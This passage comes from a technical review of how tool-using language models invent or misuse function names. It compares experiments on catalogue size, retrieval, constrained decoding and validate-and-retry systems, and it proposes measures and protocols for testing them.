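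A run succeeded only if it met nine conditions, such as giving the exact answer, citing the right records and staying within set limits. The prompt told models never to call an unlisted function, but none of the nine conditions required every called function to be listed, so the results measure task failure rather than hallucinated calls.

Increasing the catalogue from 8 functions to 128 lowered the success rate by 12.3 percentage points (95% interval 9.9 to 14.6). In those runs, the catalogue shrank to the needed functions as soon as the model successfully called one of them. A real system could not do this without already knowing which functions were needed. When all 128 functions stayed visible, the success rate fell by 17.5 points.

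Most of the 12.3 points came from runs that reached the token limit and had little to do with choosing between functions. Each reply was limited to 1,024 tokens, and on many services the model's reasoning counts towards that limit. The share of runs that ended at the limit rose from 1.6% with 8 functions to 13.6% with 128. Of the 411 runs that did so with 128 functions, 391 ended before the model had made any call. The researchers could see what the cut-off first replies contained for nine configurations. Of those 171 replies, 120 contained only reasoning, although 95 of the 120 came from one model, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

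The researchers then raised the limit to 16,384 tokens for the six configurations that hit it most often. The loss from the larger menu shrank from 43.7 points to 2.7. This is strong evidence that the limit caused most of the loss in those configurations, because the models, tasks and functions were the same in both conditions.

A smaller increase in the limit would have led to the wrong conclusion. In another test with a limit of 4,096 tokens, two configurations still hit the limit in 20 to 25% of runs with the larger menu, and their combined loss fell only from 23.6 points to 21.3. Reply lengths in successful runs were a poor guide to whether the original limit was high enough, because they excluded runs that hit the limit, which could not succeed. The median reply in successful runs had 152 tokens and 99% had no more than 476, which made the original limit look generous.

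The results for individual configurations show that the limit is not the whole explanation:

| Configuration | Runs with 128 functions that hit the limit | Change in success, menu shrinks | Change in success, full menu stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0.0 | +1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0% | +2.8 | −16.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.7% | −18.1 | −20.8 |
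| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.4% | −52.1 | −50.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 56.2% | −53.5 | −59.7 |

The first column covers runs in which the menu shrank. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash lost 18.1 points even though it almost never hit the limit. GPT-5.6 Luna lost points only when the full menu stayed visible. The cause of that 16.7-point drop is unclear because the researchers did not repeat the condition with a higher limit. Two of the strongest models lost nothing in either condition. These differences are not visible in the averages over all 21 configurations.

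The benchmark's error labels can also be misleading. Its grader checked the nine conditions in order and recorded the first one that failed. It labelled 849 failures "selection", which suggests that the model called the wrong tool, but the model made no call in any of those runs, and 838 of them hit the output limit. Counting these failures as wrong-tool calls would overstate the total by 849.

Xu and colleagues found a smaller effect on a different benchmark, ToolSandbox. When they gave twelve configurations every available tool instead of the selection intended for each task, success changed by −2.9 points, with an interval from −7.0 to +0.5. The full catalogue added about 16,900 tokens per task, an increase much easier to detect than any loss of success.

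### Finding a tool among 2,048

The researchers tested catalogues of 32, 512 and 2,048 functions, using a search component that returned a shortlist of 16. One version of the component matched words, and the other first picked the right service and then ranked its functions. With 2,048 functions, the shortlist contained the needed functions 19.4% of the time with word matching and 77.8% of the time with the service-first method.

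Success meant that the shortlist contained the needed functions and the model selected them; the model did not have to finish the task. Increasing the catalogue from 32 functions to 2,048 lowered the success rate by 79.6 points with word matching and by 21.6 points with the service-first method. The shortlist always had 16 functions, so the catalogue's size affected the results through the search component, which works the same way whichever model receives the shortlist.

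This experiment cannot show whether a failed search leads a model to invent function names. In 1,113 of 4,536 runs, the needed functions were missing from the shortlist, and the run ended before the model received anything. Ending these runs early is a sensible way to save money in a test of search methods, but it removes the cases in which a model is probably most likely to invent a function.

A rough calculation shows how much those cases could matter. If a shortlist contains the needed functions with probability $a$, the plan-level rate is

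$$P = aP_1 + (1 - a)P_0,$$

where $P_1$ is the rate when the functions are on the shortlist and $P_0$ is the rate when they are missing. Take invented rates of 2% for $P_1$ and 24% for $P_0$. With word matching, $P$ would be 19.7%, and with the service-first method it would be 6.9%. The model, the catalogue and the length of the menu are the same in both cases. A study that reported only the number of functions would leave out the main reason for the difference.

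Comparisons of search methods across catalogue sizes also need to allow for luck. A random shortlist of 16 from 32 functions contains any given function half the time, but a random shortlist from 2,048 contains it only 0.8% of the time. One correction divides the observed share $s$ by the share expected by chance, $q$, and expresses the result in bits:

$$b = \log_2 \frac{s}{q}.$$

For a task that needs one function, a perfect score with 32 functions corresponds to only 1 bit. With 2,048 functions, the word-matching score of 19.4% corresponds to 4.6 bits and the service-first score of 77.8% to 6.6 bits. By this measure, even the weaker method is far more selective with 2,048 functions than a perfect shortlist could be with 32. The correction is useful for judging the search method, but it doesn't help a user whose shortlist lacks the needed function.

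### Extra tools in whole plans and next steps

Sun and colleagues tested much smaller increases, but on models that wrote a whole plan in advance. They took 150 tasks that asked for a complete plan and 150 that asked for the next one to three actions. They made five versions of each task by adding 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 irrelevant tools that resembled the real ones, which gave 1,500 cases. A language model judged whether each plan was correct, so the main results count failed plans.

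| Model | Correct whole plans, no extra tools | Correct whole plans, extra tools | Change | Change for next steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.3% | 55.4% | −22.0 | −6.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.3% | 40.2% | −13.1 | +1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 67.0% | −12.3 | −0.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.2% | 69.9% | −7.3 | +2.9 |
| Qwen3VL-235B | 30.7% | 29.7% | −1.0 | +1.5 |

The figures with extra tools are averages over the five quantities, and each figure without them comes from only 150 tasks. Changes of three or four points could easily be chance, but the losses of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on whole plans are too large to put down to chance.

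Sun and colleagues attribute the contrast to plan length. A whole plan requires many choices, so a slightly higher risk at each one adds up, as it does in the plan-level rate. GPT-5's results roughly fit this explanation. With extra tools, it produced 92% as many correct next steps as before and 72% as many correct whole plans, and a ratio of 92% at each of four independent choices would give about 72%. The explanation fits Gemini 2.5 Flash less well, since its next steps did not get worse.

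Choosing an extra tool does not seem to explain all the failures either. GPT-5 used extra tools 115 times in whole plans. Its loss of 22 points amounts to about 165 additional failures among the 750 plans it wrote with extra tools available. If the count of 115 covers all 750 plans, at least 50 of those failures were in plans that used no extra tool. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters used extra tools 108 times and lost only 1.5 points. The longer prompt may have harmed GPT-5's plans in other ways, such as causing it to overlook a constraint.

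The benchmark's "hallucination" category covers fabricated facts and made-up intermediate results, rather than invented functions. With extra tools, GPT-5's rate in this category was 1.9%, the average of its rates on the benchmark's main tests of whole plans (3.8%) and next steps (0%). Its rate of tool-use errors was 15.8%, compared with 2.3% and 8.2% respectively on the main tests. Those tests used more tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that extra tools led GPT-5 to misuse tools more often without making it fabricate more facts.

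The benchmark's results do not rule out that extra tools affected out-of-catalogue calls, because none of its six error categories is reserved for functions that do not exist.

### Experiments that count nonexistent tools

*TOOLMATH* carefully tests the effect of catalogue size and has a label for nonexistent tools. Choi and colleagues turned the solution steps of competition mathematics problems into 12,369 small Python functions. For each problem, they prepared an ordered list of distractors and showed the model the first 5, 10, 20 or 50. Each larger set contains the smaller ones, so differences between sizes don't come from drawing different tools. They repeated this at five levels of similarity to the needed functions, from distractors for another branch of mathematics to distractors with shared keywords and meaning.

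The number of distractors made little difference to the share of correct answers. These are the results at the highest level of similarity, for problems with different numbers of dependent steps:

| Model | Distractors | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 81% | 78% | 65% | 62% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50 | 82% | 85% | 68% | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5 | 82% | 74% | 63% | 53% |
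| Qwen 2.5 7B | 50 | 79% | 73% | 65% | 54% |

Accuracy depended far more on the number of steps than on the number of distractors. The way the researchers built the lists may partly explain this. At the two highest levels of similarity, they ranked the distractors from most to least similar, so the first five are the most confusing, the next 45 are progressively easier to rule out, and the larger set has a lower average similarity. At the other three levels, they drew distractors at random, which avoids this problem, and accuracy did not decline consistently there either. Fifty distractors may be too few to matter in this kind of task.

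The label "tool hallucination" applies when at least one call uses a name that is not in the list provided, which matches the definition of an out-of-catalogue call. People assigned the label by reading 100 failed attempts for each model. But the published frequencies cover only one condition, with five distractors at the middle level of similarity. Other charts compare attempts with needed tools only, with distractors added, and with distractors only, again using five distractors. These charts show how often one type of error accompanies another, and those percentages cannot be converted into a frequency for nonexistent tools. The sample also contains only failures, so the published frequencies are not rates for all attempts.

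When two functions had the same name, Choi and colleagues added suffixes to produce names such as `solve_linear_a` and `solve_linear_b`. A model that wrote `solve_linear` would be calling a function that does not exist, although it had nearly copied a real name. Larger catalogues usually have more duplicates and need more suffixes, so in a future count, errors caused by the suffixes could look like an effect of catalogue size.

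*The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), also known as Toolathlon, provides the evidence on nonexistent tool names in more realistic work. It has 108 tasks that use real applications, such as email, spreadsheets and online shops. The models saw between 28 and 128 tools per task, with an average of 69.9. Li and colleagues counted calls to nonexistent tools separately from errors that real tools returned. All the models got errors from real tools, but the leading models made few calls to nonexistent ones.

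That is good evidence that a catalogue of several dozen tools does not, by itself, make a strong model produce made-up tool names often. The leading models were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken. The agents also worked one step at a time and received the result of each call, so the finding may not apply to plans written in advance.

The benchmark cannot show how catalogue size affects the number of nonexistent names, because the number of tools depends on the task. A task with 128 tools involves different applications from a task with 28 and is probably harder for other reasons. For most models, runs with tool errors succeeded less often, but a difficult task could cause both the errors and the failure.

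### Catalogue size for agents that write code

Rai built a test world with 42 tools and added up to 1,958 real tools as distractors, giving catalogues of 42, 200 and 2,000 tools. He measured success, the number of tokens and the time taken, so this is another study of task failure. His main experiment used 119 tasks and three models to compare ways of presenting the tools, and did not vary the catalogue size.

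That experiment still tests the effect of catalogue size. In one setup the model received every tool definition, and in the other a small model first picked about 2.6 tools per task. The shorter list raised Nemotron-3-Nano's success rate from 36.1% to 56.3%. A Gemma model scored 86.6% in both setups, and Qwen3.8-27B fell from 85.7% to 82.4%. The small model left out a needed tool in 3 of the 119 tasks.

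For agents that write scripts, the content of each tool definition mattered more than adding a component to pick the tools. Removing the description of what each tool returns lowered the success rate in code mode by 39.5 points for Nemotron and 22.7 points for Gemma. An experiment on catalogue size would therefore need equally detailed return descriptions for every tool. If the original 42 tools had careful descriptions and the added ones did not, the model could pick the right tool just by choosing the best-documented one.

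The results at 2,000 tools come from exploratory runs. In one of them, the setup with the small model became 14 times slower because the agent could ask for more tools without limit after a bad selection. A tester should therefore fix the number of retries before comparing catalogue sizes, or the agent may get more attempts with a larger catalogue than with a small one.

Some of these experiments vary the number of tools and others count nonexistent names, but none reports how that count changes with catalogue size. They do not show whether a larger catalogue makes a model invent more functions.

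### A protocol for size experiments

A tester can measure the effect of catalogue size with methods these studies already use. The tester uses the same set of solvable tasks at every size. For each task, the tester prepares one ordered list of distractors, then uses the first part of it for a small catalogue and more of it for a large one. To keep similarity constant, the tester should draw the distractors at random from functions that are about equally similar to the needed ones, and shuffle them. Someone also has to check that none of the distractors can do the task.

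Distractor functions in the catalogue should not have names that the model writes when it is given no catalogue. Otherwise, a larger catalogue will contain more of the names the model tends to guess, and the count of invented names will fall for that reason alone. The order of the functions in the prompt should also be random, so that the needed ones are not always at the top.

Suppose the tester wants to compare menus of 10, 40 and 160 functions and catalogues of 160, 640 and 2,560. That looks like nine experiments, but the model's prompt depends only on the menu. The tester can generate one set of plans per menu, with the needed functions always included, and check each set against all three catalogues:

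```
for each menu size in 10, 40, 160:
    write one plan per task, with the needed functions on the menu
    for each catalogue size in 160, 640, 2560:
        check the same plans against that catalogue

for each catalogue size in 160, 640, 2560:
    let the search component choose a menu of 10
    write one plan per task, even if a needed function is missing
    check the plans against that catalogue
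```

The first loop separates the effect of the menu from coincidences in the catalogue. The second loop adds the effect of search, so its results need two rows for each catalogue size, one for tasks where the search component found the needed functions and one for tasks where it missed them.

The output limit has to be high enough for the largest catalogue, and the tester should check this by counting the replies that reach it. Xu and colleagues accepted a limit if no more than 5% of runs reached it. That is too many for rare errors. If the tester is looking for a difference of two percentage points, 5% of missing plans could hide or create it, so a threshold of 1% or lower would be safer.

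The results should give separate counts of out-of-catalogue calls, wrong-tool calls and failed tasks at each size, with the number of off-menu names beside them. Here is part of such a table for 1,200 tasks and 6,000 calls, with invented numbers:

| Menu | Catalogue | Off-menu names | Out-of-catalogue calls | Wrong-tool calls | Failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 160 | 120 | 112 | 80 | 180 |
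| 10 | 2,560 | 120 | 88 | 95 | 172 |
| 160 | 160 | 150 | 150 | 220 | 250 |
| 160 | 2,560 | 150 | 112 | 244 | 238 |

Enlarging the menu and the catalogue together can hide the effect of each. The larger menu led the model to write 30 more names that were not on it, but the larger catalogue happened to contain 38 of the 150 off-menu names. As a result, the top and bottom rows both show 112 out-of-catalogue calls, and size would appear to have no effect in a study that compared only those rows. Some of the 38 calls did the job, so fewer tasks failed with the larger catalogue. Others did something else and raised the number of wrong-tool calls.

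The number of tasks needed depends on how rare the errors are. A tester who treated the two sets of plans as unrelated would need about 1,140 plans at each catalogue size to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the plan-level rate from 2% to 4%. A paired comparison may need fewer. With 100 tasks, the tester would expect two affected plans with the small catalogue and four with the large one, a difference that chance could easily produce.

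## Comparing systems that prevent or repair invalid calls

A developer can reduce out-of-catalogue calls by adding better examples or a list of valid names to the prompt, or by training the model on the catalogue. Software can also block invalid names while the model writes, or check the finished plan for them and ask for another if it contains any. A lower measured rate of invalid calls does not always mean that users get better plans.

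### Retrieval and training at Microsoft

*A Comparative Study of DSL Code Generation* (Bassamzadeh and Methani, 2024) compared two ways of getting a model to write office workflows with about 700 available functions. One was Codex, an OpenAI code model, trained further on 67,000 pairs of requests and workflows. The other was GPT-4 without extra training, but with a search component that added 5 or 20 example workflows to the prompt for each request. The test set had 1,000 workflows. Both models are long out of date, but the study is still a good example of how hard such comparisons are to interpret.

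They measured the share of workflows that their parser could not read, the share with at least one made-up function name, and the share with at least one made-up parameter. They also compared each workflow with a reference. If $A$ and $B$ are the two lists of function names, the score is

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{LCS}(A, B)}{\max(|A|, |B|)},$$

where LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, the longest series of names that appears in both lists in the same order, with gaps allowed. In their example, a user wants a message posted in Microsoft Teams whenever somebody creates a new form:

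```
reference   CreateFormWebhook, PostMessageToConversation
model       CreateFormWebhook, MyProfile_V2, PostMessageToConversation
```

The common subsequence has two names and the longer list has three, so the similarity is 2/3, or 0.67. The unneeded profile lookup lowers the score by a third. The harmless variant of the Acme plan, which looked up the contact first and also read the contract, would get the same score (4/6).

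A workflow gets a similarity score of zero if the parser cannot read it or if it contains a made-up function name, however good the rest is. Made-up parameters do not affect the score. The similarity score therefore reflects some of the same errors that the other measures count.

The researchers then varied what GPT-4 received. The baseline was five examples whose requests had similar wording to the user's. The alternative was to train the search component to find requests whose workflows use similar functions. They also tried adding the definitions of the functions in the examples. These are the changes from the baseline, in percentage points:

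| Examples | Chosen by | Definitions | Unparsed | Made-up names | Made-up parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Wording | Yes | +2.75 | −4.30 | −20.16 |
| 5 | Functions used | No | −0.61 | −3.53 | −1.04 |
| 5 | Functions used | Yes | +0.68 | −6.29 | −19.99 |
| 20 | Wording | No | −3.37 | −7.34 | −15.17 |
| 20 | Functions used | No | −2.85 | −8.49 | −14.58 |

Definitions and better-chosen examples together cut made-up names by 6.29 points and made-up parameters by about 20 points. Almost all of the improvement in parameters came from the definitions. For names, 20 examples without definitions worked better than five examples with definitions. Adding definitions also raised the share of unparsed workflows in every comparison, which a developer who looked only at made-up names would miss.

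The trained Codex model did slightly better than retrieval on function names. GPT-4 with 20 examples and two sets of definitions had made-up names in 0.94 percentage points more workflows than Codex, or about nine more per 1,000. It also had made-up parameters in 2.03 points more workflows, but 2.74 points fewer unparsed workflows. The systems used different models as well as different methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either.

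Training has a weakness when developers add functions later, because the model has not seen them. For *Plan with Code*, Bassamzadeh and Methani removed ten functions from the training data, retrained Codex, and tested it and the retrieval system on 136 workflows that needed those functions. Retrieval scored 0.07 higher on similarity, and the share of its workflows with made-up function names was 1.98 percentage points lower. However, its share of unparsed workflows was 12.23 points higher, and its share with made-up parameters was 13.11 points higher. These errors were probably more common because there were no examples of the unseen functions, so the search component supplied poor matches.

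Retrieval's advantage in avoiding made-up names is very weak evidence, since 1.98% of 136 is fewer than three workflows. Retrieval also produced about 17 more unreadable workflows, and the advantage would disappear if three of those contained a made-up name. Its higher similarity is more convincing, because every unreadable workflow scored zero.

Both studies publish only differences, so readers cannot tell how often either system made up a function name. A drop of 6.29 points could be from 11% to about 5%, which more than halves the rate, or from 50% to about 44%, which cuts it by only about an eighth. Using 20 examples, better selection and definitions together reduced made-up names by about 10 points, so the baseline rate must have been at least about 10%.

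The denominator is also uncertain. In the text of the July paper, Bassamzadeh and Methani divide by all workflows in the sample, but in their formula they divide by only the parsed ones. The choice can affect the comparison because the systems differed in how many workflows the parser could read.

### Giving the model the list of names

*Hallucination Mitigation in Large Language Model-Based Tool Recommendation* (Menxhiqi and Marinova, 2026) reports a much larger improvement, but most of it comes from the choice of baseline. The study tested a website that recommends engineering software from an approved list of 82 products. The "tools" are programs for tasks such as designing circuit boards, so the models recommended products rather than calling functions. The study is still relevant because the list is closed, like a tool catalogue.

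They sent 6,912 requests to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The share of recommended products that were not on the list fell from 59–74%, depending on the model, to 3.3–14.9%. They counted each product name once per response, so the rate resembles a call-level rate with repeats removed. These are the averages for the three companies' standard models, without their reasoning modes:

| Added to the request | Models of January 2026 | Models of February 2026 |
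|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.3% | 66.7% |
| Required JSON format | 75.4% | 81.8% |
| Database records of relevant products | 22.1% | 19.1% |
| List of names, with an order to use no others | 12.2% | 8.2% |
| Records and list | 11.0% | 8.1% |
| Records, list and JSON format | 6.8% | 7.5% |

The models in the top row never received the site's list, so they could not have ignored it. Their 65% measures how little the list overlaps with the software that models usually recommend. The row with the list of names is a fairer baseline for a system whose prompt already includes its catalogue. Compared with that baseline, the full setup lowered the newer models' average only from 8.2% to 7.5%.

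None of the 197 most common off-list names was a made-up product. Menxhiqi and Marinova classified these names, which covered 76.5% of the mentions they considered, and found that 59.3% were real products missing from the list, 22.6% were near-misses for listed products, and 18.0% were vague labels such as "Practical Tips". Rarer names may include some inventions, but the headline rate mostly measures how well the models kept to the list.

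Requiring JSON without supplying the list made the results worse for every model. Menxhiqi and Marinova suggest that a required field for a product name leads the model to fill it with something. This is plausible, but their detector may explain part of the increase. In a check of 50 responses, it missed 27 names in free text and only one in JSON, so the free-text baseline is probably too low. If about half of the 485 names it found came from free text, correcting for the misses would raise the baseline from 65% to about 69%, which accounts for some but not all of the increase.

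A low rate per name can still leave many users with a bad recommendation. With the full setup, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended an average of 19 products per response, and 13.3% of them were off the list. At least one off-list name appeared in 91.7% of its responses, close to the 93% expected if errors were independent. The paper's summary gives a range of 35 to 63% of responses, which excludes this result.

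The requests cost $180.98 in total, or about 2.6 cents each. The list of 82 names takes about 200 tokens, while the database records take 2,000 to 7,000. For the newer models, the list alone gave nearly all the benefit with a small part of the added text. A catalogue of thousands of functions would first need a search component, and any functions it missed would limit the benefit.

### Describing each function's parameters

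*Mitigating API Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Mali, 2026), a master's project, reports both accuracy and costs. It used 7,784 programming tasks covering 1,946 functions of Amazon's cloud service. A checker parsed each program and compared its calls with the functions' schemas. Mali tried adding compact descriptions of how to call functions ("contracts") to every prompt, adding them only when a trained model predicted that they would help, and repairing programs that failed the check.

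| Method | Pass rate | Failures per 1,000 tasks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 84.8% | 152 | 1 |
| Contracts | 98.4% | 16 | "far higher" |
| Contracts where predicted to help | 97.97% | 20 | Not stated |
| Repair | 96.6% | 34 | "minimal overhead" |
| Prediction and repair | 98.63% | 14 | 1.16 |

The costs come from the project's summary, where 1.16 means 16% more than with no help. The best combination beats contracts alone by only 0.23 percentage points, or about 18 tasks if the test used all 7,784. Its advantage is achieving nearly the same result at a much lower cost.

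Most of the failures without help were invalid or missing parameters, so the 15.2% failure rate is not an out-of-catalogue rate. Contracts may therefore have improved the pass rate without changing how often the model invented functions. The pass rate also does not measure whether a program did what the user wanted.

Repair results need extra caution because a checker guided the repairs. If the same checker also gave the final grade, the model had a chance to fix exactly the faults being graded. A fair test would grade the repaired programs by a different method, such as running them against a simulated service and comparing the outcome with the request.

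### Blocking invalid names as the model writes

Constrained decoding prevents out-of-catalogue calls altogether, by restricting the model's output while it is generated so that only permitted names can appear. The software repeats these steps for every token:

1. The model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary.
2. A checker tests each token by adding it to the text so far and asking whether the result could still be the start of a permitted plan.
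3. The software sets the probability of every failing token to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to 100%.
4. The software picks the next token from those that remain.

If $p_j$ is the model's probability for token $j$, and $m_j$ is 1 for a permitted token and 0 for any other, the new probability is

$$p'_j = \frac{m_j\,p_j}{\sum_k m_k\,p_k}.$$

Suppose the model has written `calendar.` in the Acme plan. With invented probabilities, the next step might look like this:

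```
next token   model's probability   permitted   new probability
schedule            60%               no              0%
create              25%               yes            71%
find                10%               yes            29%
all others           5%               no              0%
```

The model can no longer write `calendar.schedule_meeting`. After `create`, the checker permits only the rest of `calendar.create_event`.

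*Synchromesh* (Poesia, Polozov and colleagues, 2022) developed this approach for programs that must follow rules about names and types as well as syntax. Its checker, called a completion engine, permits only valid continuations. In a database query, for example, it permits only columns that exist in the relevant table. A model's tokens often begin or end in the middle of a name, so the algorithm also checks whether an unfinished name can still become a valid one.

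They tested it together with better-chosen examples, the selection method that Bassamzadeh and Methani later adapted. These are the results for Codex on a language for calendar requests:

| Method | Valid programs | Correct programs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 79% | 45% |
| Constrained decoding | 97% | 46% |
| Better examples | 90% | 63% |
| Both | 99% | 63% |

Constrained decoding removed most of the invalid programs but made only one more program in 100 correct, while better examples made 18 more in 100 correct despite leaving more programs invalid. Ranking the methods by validity would therefore put the less useful one first for a user who wants a meeting booked correctly. Constrained decoding helped more with database queries, where it raised Codex's accuracy from 56% to 61%.

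A larger test from July 2026 also found that valid calls are often wrong. In *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026) reused their 395 tasks on services such as Slack and Google Calendar. Their software turned each service's specification into rules for the decoder. Once the model chose a type of request, it could write only an address that accepts that type, and then only parameters defined for that address. It could not end the call until it had supplied every required parameter.

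Without help, the open models that produced any working code wrote an invalid combination of address and request type in 31% of tasks on average. With the constraint, no model wrote any invalid combinations. The average share of correct requests rose from 13% to 28%. Even when the prompt supplied the right address, the constrained models got only 57% of requests right.

The rise from 13% to 28% is hard to interpret because the two averages cover different models. Maninger and colleagues leave models that produced no working code out of each average, and several of those models began to produce some under the constraint. Their finding that every model improved on these tasks is stronger evidence that the constraint helps, but on a smaller set of 28 tasks from real software projects, 6 of 23 models got worse.

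The constraint also reduced the average share of programs that ran from 92% to 81%, though the two averages again cover different models. This may be because the constraint forces a model away from the text it would normally write. The prototype generated tokens 67 to 76% more slowly, whereas the method of Poesia and colleagues added only 8% to the time, so the slowdown depends heavily on the software.

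*Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs* (2025) reports that its method, MARIN, lowered two measures of hallucination by 67.52% and 73.56% compared with retrieval. Like Microsoft's differences, these percentages alone don't show how common hallucination was before or after. A fall of about two-thirds could be from 30% to 10% or from 3% to 1%.

### Where the error goes

If two systems use constrained decoding correctly, both have an out-of-catalogue rate of zero, even if one completes twice as many tasks as the other. The rate is then useful only for testing the software. Any flagged call means the constraint has a gap or the decoder and the checker use different versions of the catalogue.

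When the constraint blocks an invalid call, the model may call the wrong tool instead. Suppose the catalogue lacks `calendar.create_event`, and the only name permitted after `calendar.` is `calendar.find_slot`. In the example above, the model gave `find` a probability of 10%, and the software now raises it to 100%. The plan looks up a free slot a second time, creates no event, and then emails Acme's contact about the meeting. Without the constraint, the model would probably have written `schedule_meeting`, and a strict dispatcher would have stopped the plan before the email.

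Developers can reduce this risk by letting the model output an abstention, such as the `cannot_do` response described earlier, instead of a function name. But the model may already have written `calendar.` before it reaches the point where the function it needs is missing. The format should therefore let the model decline at any step, or have it decide whether to decline before it writes the first call.

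A tester with access to the model's probabilities can recover some of the lost information by recording how often the constraint blocked the model's most likely token. If this happened at 5% of function names in one system and 0.1% in another, the first model relies much more on the constraint. The tester should count only blocked tokens in function names, because a blocked space or quotation mark is weak evidence of which function the model would have chosen.

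### Checking the plan and asking again

In a validate-and-retry system, the model can write any tool name. Software checks the plan before running it. If a name is not in the catalogue, the software sends the model an error and asks for a new version. This repeats until a plan passes or the model runs out of attempts.

A study of such a system should report the rate for first attempts and the rate for final plans. Suppose a model's first plan contains an out-of-catalogue call 20% of the time, and each retry fixes 80% of the plans that failed. After two retries, the final rate is

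$$20\% \times 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.8\%.$$

Another model with a first-attempt rate of 0.8% and no retries would have the same final rate. The first system writes an average of 1.24 plans per task and takes longer whenever the first plan fails. It would also fail far more often without the checker. The final rate matters most to a user, but a developer choosing a model needs the first-attempt rate as well.

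Akash and Gupta, in *Tool-Existence Hallucination Is Tier-Dependent*, tested a single retry on multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard and measured the share of calls to nonexistent tools. Six sizes of the open model Qwen3 made 14 such calls out of 973 without the retry and none out of 945 with it. Five versions of Claude made none in 2,599 calls even without the retry.

The retry clearly helped the Qwen3 models, although their true error rate could still be about 0.3% by the rule of three, or higher if errors cluster. Claude had no such errors to fix, and it completed slightly fewer of the 60 test tasks under the strictest standard with the retry. The drop could be chance, but it is a good reason to measure task success as well as calls to nonexistent tools.

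Akash and Gupta also tried an error message that did not list the valid tool names. With this message, none of the 253 calls by the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model named a nonexistent tool. They conclude that the form of the message matters more than the list. The sample is too small to be sure, since zero in 253 is compatible with a rate of up to 1.2%, and the highest rate for any size of Qwen3 without a retry was only 1.87%.

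When developers combine several methods, the before and after figures may not show which one worked. The system in *ToolRLA* lists all tools in the prompt and returns an error for unknown names, and examples of recovery make up about 5% of the model's first round of training. The appendix attributes a drop in hallucinated calls from about 8% to under 1% to these defences. But the 8% was measured after the first round, and the lower figure came after a later round of reinforcement learning, which may explain most of the drop.

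Retries are safest before any part of the plan runs. If the system discovers an invalid tool name during execution, restarting the plan could send the same email twice. Measuring only task success can miss these failed attempts, since about a third of the successful runs in *StateMirror* contained a hallucinated call. For systems that retry during execution, testers should also count repeated actions.

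### Measures that belong beside the rate

A system that writes no plans has no out-of-catalogue calls, and one whose code never runs can also score 0% on invalid calls. In the study by Maninger and colleagues, seven models produced no code that ran when they had to write the whole request without constraints. The results list each of them with 0% invalid addresses and 0% correct requests. The checker could inspect only requests from working code, but the percentages were calculated over all tasks, so code that failed to run counted as having no invalid addresses.

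*Benchmarking Web API Integration Code Generation* illustrates the opposite distortion. If a model always picks the right address but makes syntax errors in half of its answers, its address score is 50% over all tasks and 100% over the answers that run. Reporting both scores and the share of answers that ran shows where the problem is.

The same thing happens with abstention. Suppose four systems receive 1,000 tasks, of which 900 are solvable and 100 need a function that the catalogue lacks. In this invented example, the system with constrained decoding has no way to decline:

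| Measure | No protection | Constrained decoding | Check and retry | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-catalogue, first plan | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Out-of-catalogue, final plan | 60 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Usable plans | 850 | 970 | 905 | 0 |
| Plans with a wrong-tool call | 50 | 160 | 65 | 0 |
| Abstentions on solvable tasks | 10 | 0 | 15 | 900 |
| Tasks handled correctly | 840 | 790 | 890 | 100 |
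| Cost per task | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 0.20 |

The system that always abstains has a hallucinated-call rate of zero but handles only the 100 impossible tasks correctly. Constrained decoding also has a rate of zero and gives the most usable plans, but it completes fewer tasks than the system with no protection. Checking and retrying gives users the best results, although its final rate is not zero.

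A comparison should therefore report at least these measures beside the out-of-catalogue rate:

- Usable plans: plans that the checker can read, that contain at least one call, and that have no out-of-catalogue calls, divided by all tasks.
- Wrong-tool rate: calls to real but unsuitable functions, divided by all calls, or plans with such a call divided by all plans.
- Abstention on solvable tasks: tasks the system wrongly declined, divided by all solvable tasks.
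- Task success: solvable tasks completed and impossible tasks correctly declined, divided by all tasks.
- Cost: tokens, time and money per task, including every retry and any extra model that searches or checks.

Cost per task can mislead in the same way as the rate, because a system can lower it by abstaining. Dividing total cost by the number of tasks handled correctly avoids this. In the example, that gives 1.19 with no protection, 1.33 with constrained decoding, 1.24 with retries and 2.00 for the system that always abstains. This figure does not include the harm from a bad plan, so a developer whose assistant can delete records may still prefer a system with a higher cost that makes fewer wrong-tool calls.

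To learn which method works best, the tester should use the same model, tasks, catalogue and output limit for all of them, and add one method at a time. Menxhiqi and Marinova did this for most of their combinations, so they could show that most of the improvement came from the list of names. The tester should include tasks with renamed tools, where several existing methods made errors more common, and report whether task success fell, as it did after one fix in *The Reasoning Trap*. When a company offers a model only through its own service, outsiders may be unable to add constraints. Maninger and colleagues could not constrain GPT-4o for this reason, and they left it out of their averages because including it only in the conditions without constraints would have made those conditions look better.
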